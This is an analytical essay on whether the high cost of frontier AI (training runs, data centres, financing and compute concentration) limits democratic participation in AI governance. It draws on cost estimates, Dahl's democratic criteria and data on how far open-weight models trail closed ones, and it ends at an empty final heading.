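# Whether the Cost of Frontier AI Limits Democratic Participation in Its Governance

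## The argument and the terms it uses

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks in many fields. Few companies build them, and doing so costs billions of dollars. AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and decisions that determine how companies build and release AI and how people use it. Critics of the industry argue that whoever pays for frontier AI also decides what becomes of it, and that promises to democratise AI policy are hollow while entering the field costs so much.

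The cost at issue is capital intensity, which is how much a producer must invest in equipment and other fixed costs before it can make or sell anything. A steelworks, for example, needs far more of this investment than a translation agency. In frontier AI, the largest need is for compute, the computing power that developers use to create and run models. It comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, lists other expenses: fast memory, networking, electricity, cooling, engineers' labour and a long series of experiments.

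Developers use compute for training and inference. A training run is the computation that produces a model. The chips process an enormous body of data and adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until the model predicts that data well. Developers make many trial runs before the final run, which produces the version they release. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A training run costs the same however many people use the model, while the cost of inference grows with every request. A developer can rent chips from a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that owns very large data centres and rents out computing, but someone still had to raise the capital to buy those chips.

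### Premises and versions

The media scholar Zuckerman, in *AI’s railroad to corruption*, put nearly the whole argument in one place in November 2026. Facebook could begin in a college dormitory, but a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars at the least, so "only the best-financed companies need apply". Zuckerman compares these companies with the American railroads of the late nineteenth century, whose owners turned economic power into political power, often by bribery. Set out as premises, the argument is this:

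1. Frontier AI needs very large investment.
2. Few organisations can make that investment.
3. The organisations that make it gain control over decisions about AI, or over public policy on AI.
4. Therefore the public has only a limited say in how AI is governed.

Company accounts can settle most questions about what frontier AI costs and who can afford it. It is harder to show that paying for AI brings control of the models or of public policy, which are two different things. A company that owns a model decides what to train it for and when to release it, because the model is its property. But a company has no vote in a legislature, so it must influence public policy through people who do. It can hire lobbyists or spend money on elections. It may also have structural power, the influence a business has because governments depend on its investment, whether or not it lobbies. For example, a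 minister who wants the jobs and tax revenue from a new data centre may soften a rule before any company asks.

The argument is also specifically about the cost of frontier AI, as distinct from the wealth of the companies that build it. Wealthy industries with modest capital needs lobby too. If AI companies owed their influence to their profits alone, cheaper training would leave that influence intact and might add to it. So anyone who blames capital intensity must predict that the public would have more say if frontier models became cheap to build.

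The premises could be used to argue for three conclusions, and they support some better than others. The strong conclusion is that democratic governance of AI is impossible while costs stay high. A single clear case of voters or legislators overruling the companies on a substantive issue would refute it. The moderate conclusion is that high costs make democratic governance harder and skew it towards those who pay. Because this is a claim about degree, testing it requires comparisons with other industries or periods. The weak conclusion is that high costs limit only who can take part in building AI. This follows almost directly from the premises about money and is compatible with complete public control. Governments regulate airliners, for example, even though hardly anyone can build one.

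Zuckerman calls the concentration of economic and political power "likely, if not inevitable", which falls between the moderate and the strong version. The railroad comparison supports the moderate one. In Zuckerman's own account, American democracy recovered through the secret ballot, ballot initiatives and investigative journalism, which took decades but did not depend on railroads becoming cheaper.

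### From a claim about research to a claim about power

The argument began as a much narrower claim about who could do AI research. In *The De-democratization of AI* (October 2020), Ahmed and Wahed examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and concluded that large firms and elite universities were crowding out other universities, in part because the others lacked enough computing power. They called this gap in computing power the "compute divide". They borrowed another researcher's definition of democratising AI, "making it possible for everyone to create artificial intelligence systems". By that definition, a field becomes less democratic when fewer people can do research in it. Ahmed and Wahed worried that a small and unrepresentative group would shape the technology, and they suggested that governments might fund a national research cloud, but they did not claim that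 legislatures had lost the ability to govern AI.

Later writers built on the finding. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) repeated it from a press account, added that those with the most computing power promote their own research agendas, and presented a proposal for a national public cloud as a response. A technical survey, *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), cited Ahmed and Wahed in its discussion of obstacles to democratisation and referred to a "concentration of power". In 2026 Marciniak cited the same work at the start of an account of how market power becomes "private governance", in which a firm's contracts and technical choices set socially important conditions that the people affected can hardly negotiate, such as what research the terms of service permit or when a provider may suspend an account. Marciniak argues that concentration does not by itself violate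 anyone's rights, and that the danger is greatest where a service is important, hard to replace, opaque and closed to effective review.

In American politics the claim has lost most of these qualifications. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill in June 2026 to give the public half ownership of the country's largest AI companies. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, quoted him as refusing to let "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" determine the technology's future "with no democratic input". His opinion article *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* blamed the industry's political spending for the failure of Congress to regulate. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reported that he returned to the theme in a Senate speech in early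 December, saying that Congress should stand up to the companies' campaign contributions and lobbying.

Taken literally, "no democratic input" is the strong version of the argument. But Sanders, a senator, proposes laws, so he must believe that Congress can still pass them. His claim that political spending keeps Congress idle would also apply to a cheap technology with rich owners. He shares little with Ahmed and Wahed beyond the word "democratic", which they apply to something different.

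### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found in *Democratising AI* that companies and commentators used "democratising" to mean at least four things, and that these could conflict.

Democratising use means making AI tools easy for many people to obtain and operate. Democratising development means helping a wider range of people to design and build AI, through shared models, training courses, simpler tools or access to compute. Democratising profits means spreading the money that AI earns through taxation, philanthropy or a "windfall clause", under which a firm binds itself in advance to give away part of any enormous profit. Democratising governance means spreading influence over decisions about whether AI should be used for some purpose, by whom, and under what limits.

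High cost directly limits only the development of AI. Someone who cannot pay for a training run cannot build a frontier model, whatever the companies' attitudes. Cost limits use less, because a provider can spread the cost of training over a very large number of customers. Seger and colleagues point out that prices keep some people from the better tools, but a subscription costs far less than a data centre. High costs also don't prevent a state from taxing the industry's profits.

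Heavy investment may democratise the use of AI while concentrating its development. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026), the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defends his firm's "buying huge amounts of compute" as a way to put AI within everyone's reach. The same purchases raise the amount of money a rival developer needs.

In his statement, Altman also promises that democratic processes, and not just AI laboratories, will decide key questions about AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* remarked that his focus was on access, and that it was unclear how the promise would work while laboratories put millions into super PACs. These are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. People can easily have access to AI without influence over it. In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate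 control*, Daly (2026) argues from a user's experience that people can choose freely from whatever a screen offers them and still have hardly any part in deciding what it offers.

Unlike the other three meanings, governance concerns a process, and that process may end in less access. Democracies restrict medicines and firearms, and they could restrict AI models too. Since scarce compute makes dangerous models harder to build, a public that feared misuse might vote to keep compute scarce. A company can also open its technology to everyone without consulting anyone. Stability AI, a British company, published its image generator Stable Diffusion for anyone to download and modify, and its chief executive presented this as the alternative to control by a "centralized, unelected entity". Seger, in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratization”?*, found this ironic because a single company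 had decided, on everyone's behalf, that a tool with harmful as well as beneficial uses should be free to all.

The high cost of AI may still affect its governance, but showing this requires a separate argument that explains how investment influences governance decisions. Findings about who publishes research papers or who can afford chips do not explain this.

### A yardstick for democratic decisions

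Judging whether such a route does damage requires an account of what makes a decision democratic. The American political scientist Robert Dahl offers a suitable one in *On Democracy* (1998). He imagines several hundred people who form an association and want to govern it as equals, and derives five criteria: effective participation, voting equality, enlightened understanding, control of the agenda and the inclusion of adults. Dahl meant these as an ideal that no real country fully attains.

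Dahl also thought that every market economy makes political influence unequal. Markets distribute wealth, information and organisation unequally, people can turn all of these into political influence, and the unequal ownership of large companies contributes "massively" to the result. But he observed that every democratic country has intervened in its markets when they caused harm, because the people harmed could vote and organise. An AI industry with more influence than ordinary citizens would therefore not be new. Anyone making the capital-intensity argument has to show that the cost of frontier AI makes this inequality worse.

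Dahl's standard of effective participation requires that all members have an equal and effective opportunity to make their views known before the association adopts a policy. On 29 September 2026, President Trump had the heads of the leading AI companies to lunch at the White House, where they signed a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that such policy is made in private meetings, without a legislative choice or a public vote. The objection is sound by Dahl's standard. It is less clear how far capital explains the lack of public participation, because the guests ran expensive companies but an elected president chose whom to invite.

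Voting equality means that every member has an equal and effective opportunity to vote and that all votes count equally. Dahl's example of a violation is an association that weights votes by property. AI companies' wealth gives them no extra votes in public elections. Giella reports that voters helped to pass 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Money may still have affected what people heard before those votes.

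Enlightened understanding is the opportunity to learn, within reasonable limits of time, about the alternative policies and their likely consequences. Cost affects this fairly directly. Marciniak notes that researchers without industrial quantities of compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier systems, which leaves citizens dependent on the companies' word. The White House agreement does little to help. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and assigns no public authority to receive reports.

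Control of the agenda means that the members alone decide which matters come up for decision. Dahl illustrates the danger of losing it with an association in which every vote is free and equal, but members may vote only on what an executive committee puts before them. Only the largest property holders may sit on the committee, so nothing that threatens them ever reaches a vote. A similar concern could apply to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up to coordinate safety testing before release and the reporting of incidents. The laboratories fund it and say they modelled it on the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. Austin points out that, unlike that body, it has no government agency above it.

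The comparison is limited because Congress can take up any of these questions whenever it likes, though it has been slow to do so. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that the bill has not advanced since it went to a Senate committee in September. Most bills in Congress die in committee, so the delay alone is poor evidence of the industry's influence. As a result of the midterms, Democrats will take over the agenda in January 2027 and choose which bills get votes and which chief executives must testify.

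Inclusion requires that all, or nearly all, adult permanent residents have the rights that the other criteria describe. Görgen complains that governments of the Global South took no part when American companies and the American president settled how the laboratories would police themselves. People in Brazil or Kenya live with the results but have no vote on them. However, Dahl framed inclusion for the residents of a single state. He treated decisions that cross borders as a separate problem for democracy and did not claim to have solved it. Cheaper chips might let more countries build their own models, but would not give their residents a vote on decisions made in the United States.

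## What frontier AI costs and who can pay for it

### The price of a training run

Developers rarely disclose what their training runs cost, so outsiders estimate it from the amount of computation. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing and spending, uses a formula that Denain and Wu (2026) set out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*:

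cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip's peak is its maximum speed according to its specifications, in FLOP per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak it reaches in practice. Multiplying the two, then multiplying by 3,600 seconds, gives the FLOP one chip performs in an hour. Dividing the run's total FLOP by this figure gives the number of chip-hours, and multiplying that by the hourly rental price per chip gives the cost in dollars.

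A hypothetical training run of 5×10^26 FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chips would cost about $0.94 billion at $2 per chip-hour. Each chip has a peak of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second, so at 30% utilisation it performs about 1.07×10^18 FLOP an hour. The run would therefore need about 468 million chip-hours, or a little over six months on a cluster of 100,000 chips.

The answer depends heavily on two uncertain inputs. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main stage of training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The same run could then cost anything from $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion:

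| Utilisation | $1.50 per chip-hour | $2.00 per chip-hour | $3.00 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1.40 billion | $1.87 billion | $2.81 billion |
| 30% | $0.70 billion | $0.94 billion | $1.40 billion |
| 35% | $0.60 billion | $0.80 billion | $1.20 billion |

Technical choices also affect the estimate. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, raises the cost because the model spends much of the time generating answers, which lowers utilisation. Training with less precise numbers increases a chip's peak speed, which would cut the estimate by about a third.

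### What the final run leaves out

The formula covers only the cost of the final training run and leaves out trial runs, synthetic training data and models that developers never release. Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs with total spending on research and development compute at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs. Final runs also made up a minority of the spending at two much smaller Chinese developers, with 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax.

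The Chinese spending figures come from documents that both companies published before listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu used the formula to estimate the cost of each company's released models, assuming that the company paid for the computation about three months before release. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs. For OpenAI they relied on an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

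Three companies are a small sample, and their individual shares are uncertain. MiniMax's share depends on a video model that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, and without its video models the share drops to about 12%. Z.ai's total excludes the hardware it owns. Final runs also probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

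Even so, the comparison suggests that a new entrant would need far more money than its final training run costs. If a developer's only final run of the year cost $0.94 billion and its spending followed one of these three patterns, its research compute would cost between $4.1 billion and $9.8 billion. A company that copies the leaders might skip some of the experiments. The higher share that MiniMax spent on final runs is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share is not.

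*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of final training runs had multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016, based on 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by computation when they came out. This cost includes electricity and the value that chips lose during a run as better chips appear. By this measure GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million. Buying the hardware for it cost about $800 million. The smaller figure is a fair price for GPT-4 itself because the owner can use the chips again, but capital intensity concerns the larger sum, which someone had to provide before the run could start.

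The paper forecast that the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. A cost of $40 million growing by a factor of 2.4 a year reaches $1.1 billion after 3.8 years. Uncertainty about the growth rate alone gives a range of $0.6 billion to $2.3 billion.

A rough calculation from public figures suggests that the forecast was about right in scale. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research, as in 2025, and 9.6% of the research spending goes to final training runs, as in 2024, those runs will cost about $2.4 billion. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high as those from their own measure, so the comparable total is around $1.2 billion for all the models OpenAI releases in the year. Whether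 any single run has passed $1 billion depends on how OpenAI divides the money among its runs.

### Data centres and company budgets

These runs take place in AI data centres, and a typical one-gigawatt centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. One gigawatt could power roughly 800,000 average American homes. OpenAI alone was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and building that much capacity at this price would cost more than $70 billion.

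The up-front sum covers servers, the network that links them, the building, electrical substations and fibre-optic cable. To compare it with running costs, Epoch AI spread it over the years the equipment lasts and added the return that investors expect. The total comes to $8.5 billion a year, and servers make up 60% of it. Under the model's assumptions, electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total.

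These are estimates for a hypothetical American facility full of one type of Nvidia server. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment becomes obsolete after three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given a higher construction estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, according to The Information.

Company budgets have grown along with the cost of frontier AI. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that compute spending by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year.

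The companies that own most of the data centres spend far more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta forecast a combined $720–740 billion for 2026 in capital expenditure, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion.

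That total covers more than the cost of developing frontier AI. About a third of Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter went to businesses other than its cloud. The data centres also serve customers who never train a frontier model, and run systems that choose advertisements and posts for social media. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Adding the developers' spending to the total would count some costs twice, because the rent Anthropic pays helps cover the cost of the same buildings.

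### How companies raise the money

For years the largest technology companies paid for data centres with cash from their other businesses, but that cash is no longer enough. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while cash from their operations grew by 23%. It projected that capital expenditure would exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta did spend more than their operations brought in, by Fitzgerald's count. They have turned to outside investors to fill the gap. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, The Decoder reports, and Amazon sold bonds.

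Developers without a large established business have to borrow against future revenue. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annual revenue was running below $9 billion. Lenders still put up nearly the whole amount, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up solely to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Other companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres.

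Larger firms guaranteed much of this debt. Broadcom, a chip company that gains from the sale of Google's chips, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying. Google gave similar support for the data centres. Most of the lenders with Broadcom's guarantee accepted 5.75% interest, while those without it demanded 8.5%. Part of that gap exists because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. But the guarantee clearly made the loan cheaper, and a newcomer would have to find a rich company with its own reasons to offer one.

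Anthropic also sells shares. By October 2026 it had raised $141 billion from investors and had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). It could keep so much because customers were paying most of its bills, an advantage that a new entrant lacks. In November it offered shares to the public for the first time. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), allowed existing shareholders to sell shares too and keep the proceeds, so the company would not receive everything that buyers paid.

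Buyers of those shares gained little say over Anthropic. The founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no claim on the profits. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company elects the majority of the board. Another class of shares, held mainly by Anthropic's business partners, carries almost no voting rights. High costs make outside money necessary, but they do not determine how much control investors get in return.

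Observers disagree about how scarce the money is. Epoch AI concluded from the Anthropic case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The Information, introducing a panel with executives of the smaller cloud companies CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, described capital as the industry's main bottleneck. Both may be right, because Anthropic's revenue was growing faster than that of any company its size in history, and lenders who trusted it may refuse a developer with fewer customers.

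### How many developers remain

By computing power, five developers stand out. Epoch AI expresses their capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip:

| Developer | Estimated capacity, end of 2025 | 90% confidence interval | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company owns |
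| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company owns |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Parent company owns |

The estimated ranges for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's compute overlap so much that either may have had more, but Anthropic almost certainly had much less than OpenAI. Fewer companies lead on model quality. In May 2026 Epoch AI regarded OpenAI and Anthropic as the leaders, with Google DeepMind behind them in software work and Meta trying to catch up. It also expected the two leaders to extend their lead. They held perhaps 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and if they keep adding capacity a third faster than everyone else, their share will double in two and a half years.

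All five developers belong to American companies. Their nearest foreign rivals are Chinese and have much less money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. The gap in ability is smaller. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that a model from Z.ai had reached the cybersecurity skills that the American frontier had shown six to seven months earlier. So the premise that few organisations can make the investment holds for the frontier itself, which includes at most five companies, all American. Accepting a lag of some months would add a second country, China.

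### What renting solves

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and neither had to build a data centre to reach the frontier. Renting replaces a huge purchase with monthly bills, but the computation is still expensive. The $0.94 billion in the worked example is already a rental price. Rents also rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, as developers competed for a limited supply.

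The cost of compute depends partly on the length of the contract. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones, according to its prospectus. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed these contracts, along with $2.0 billion of charges for a donation scheme, for turning an operating profit into a loss. Few start-ups could absorb the higher price, but Anthropic could because it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

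A developer that wants the lower price has to commit for years. By November, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had reached $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, while its revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About half of the commitments fall due by the end of 2030. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, unlike Anthropic, can leave whenever they like. If demand disappoints, a developer that rents under such contracts is hardly better off than one that owns unused data centers.

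Renting also makes a developer dependent on its competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, but they also sell rival AI products, own stakes in the company and buy its models. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a warning in the prospectus that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". They may also learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders. OpenAI was in a similar position in 2025, when close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors).

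Anthropic has tried to spread the risk of relying on others for compute. It agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 from SpaceX, which also develops frontier models. It is also arranging to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years for dedicated data centres that partners will build and run. Only a company that can commit such sums can reduce its dependence this way. Renting somewhat widens the group of possible developers, but it leaves a few large compute owners able to favour some customers over others.

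### Chips, data and talent

High capital costs are only one reason so few companies build frontier models, and more funding would not remove the others. One is a physical shortage. Microsoft cut its 2026 capital expenditure forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. Its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply, as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Sites with a large power connection and the necessary permits are also scarce. Shortages and capital costs reinforce each other, because scarcity raises prices and favors companies that can sign long contracts early. New factories and faster permits would ease a shortage, while cheaper loans might only drive up the price of the same chips.

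There is little evidence on how much training data costs. Cottier and colleagues left the cost of acquiring it out of their estimates. Some of the most useful data may come from the leading models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. If training on a leading model's outputs saves other companies much of the cost of research, the leading companies have an incentive to restrict access to their models, and companies that cannot learn from those models fall further behind.

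Skilled staff are a larger and better documented expense. Cottier and colleagues found that researchers and engineers accounted for 29–49% of the development costs of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, when pay in shares was counted. Compute makes up a larger share of spending across whole companies. Epoch AI estimated that it accounted for about 70% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, 62% of Z.ai's and 57% of MiniMax's. Staff accounted for 23% at Z.ai and 15% at MiniMax, while Anthropic's figures do not separate staff from other costs.

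Meta and SpaceX had plenty of capital and still trailed. At the end of 2025 Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute, more than OpenAI rented, and had offered enormous pay packages to leading researchers. Several months later it was still trying to catch up. SpaceX built some of the largest data centres in the world, then rented all of one to Anthropic. Cheaper chips would let more organisations attempt a frontier model, but those organisations would still have to find people who know how to train one.

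## Falling costs and open-weight models

The cost barrier may be temporary, because the price of any given level of AI performance has fallen quickly. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million to train. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it had matched GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. Costs have fallen because chips now provide more computation per dollar and because better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed.

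### Access and performance effects

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this rising efficiency. The access effect makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more organisations can reach it. Through the performance effect, a given budget buys a better model, which helps the richest developers too. The largest investors therefore reach each new capability first, followed by companies with middling budgets. Research groups and individuals reach it last, when the largest investors have already moved further ahead.

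Suppose that a capability costs $1 billion to train today and becomes three times cheaper each year. After three years it costs about $37 million, which many more companies and governments could pay. Suppose also that the most expensive training run today costs $1 billion, and that the cost of the most expensive run grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues measured. After three years, the most expensive run costs about $14 billion, or between $8 billion and $24 billion given the uncertainty in their estimate. The leader then spends about 370 times as much as a newcomer who has just reached the frontier of three years earlier.

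Three times a year is only one estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. It comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, gives 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is ten times, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. If chip prices stay the same, these rates have very different consequences for a newcomer:

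| Yearly fall in cost | Cost of the $1 billion capability after three years | Time until it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $125 million | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | $37 million | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | $1 million | 2.0 years |
| 50 times | $8,000 | 1.2 years |

At any of these rates, the old frontier becomes affordable within several years, but the current frontier stays expensive because the leading developers also train more efficiently and keep spending more.

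Small developers may also gain less from new methods than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. In runs of about 10^15 FLOP, the transformer and later improvements together cut the compute needed by a factor of about eight. Epoch AI notes that the transformer's own advantage grew from 6.3-fold at that size to 26-fold in runs using thirty times as much compute. Estimates for frontier runs, which are far larger, extrapolate across five orders of magnitude, so nobody knows how much of an advantage this gives the leaders.

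Pilz and colleagues assume in their basic model that everyone's spending stays constant, that new methods reach everyone at once and that developers use only models they trained themselves. In practice, leading developers raise their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret, which widens the gap. But they also sell access to their models, and some developers publish theirs, so people can use capabilities they could never have paid to develop.

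The leaders' advantage shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a larger budget adds almost nothing. Followers catch up on such tasks, and the cost barrier is temporary there. But Pilz and colleagues point out that a leader can keep its customers by building its models into software they already use. In competitive fields such as financial trading and litigation, a small advantage may be enough to win.

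### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that others can run and modify it. The time these models take to match the best closed ones shows how long a capability stays exclusive to the companies that paid to create it.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by an average of four months from January to May 2026. Epoch combines results from many tests into a single index. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculated the index on random resamples of the test results and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This standard is lenient, and requiring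 a strictly higher score would raise the lag to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a simpler rule, counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, since the count rises every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days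 behind in 2026.

These figures probably understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions, perhaps because their developers train more heavily for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Part of that difference may come from outside companies hosting the open-weight models badly. Raschka also warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

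Estimates differ on whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. *How far behind are open models?* found that it had widened since January 2025. But Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in hacking, open models lagged by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for earlier models. Both AISI and CAISI, the American government's testing centre, examined Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model. CAISI still rated it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

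A lag of a few months matters most when a new capability is dangerous. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Pilz and colleagues argue that society has to prepare its defences and rules between the discovery of such a capability and its spread. By all of these estimates, that period is less than a year. Few legislatures pass a major law so quickly, and the developers make most of the decisions in the meantime.

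### Why followers spend less

Followers have stayed this close with far less compute. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for GPT-5, released five months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train, about an eleventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. At $2 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation, the training-cost formula gives about $11 million for Kimi K2.5's final run and $124 million for GPT-5's.

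Developers can cut costs by copying methods that the leaders have already tested. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Several companies also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months, some using several times less training compute. However, the leaders can copy too, especially from developers who publish their work. Denain and Wu's figures also show that followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai still use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs.

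Another way is distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek, for example, distilled R1 into several smaller models. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scored 97.3% on a set of mathematics problems. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3%, and one with only 1.5 billion scored 83.9%. The smallest model did much worse on graduate-level science questions, where it scored 33.8% against R1's 71.5%, so distillation can preserve a narrow skill better than broad ability.

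Distillation does not take much data. About 4 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, are enough to distil R1, while MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not by the factor of ten that separates many followers from the leaders. Distillation also doesn't replace the need for followers' models to learn by trial and error.

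Distillation works only if somebody else has already paid to develop a stronger model and lets outsiders use it. The low cost of Kimi K2.5 is therefore poor evidence that a newcomer could reach the frontier first for a similar sum.

### What open weights give the public

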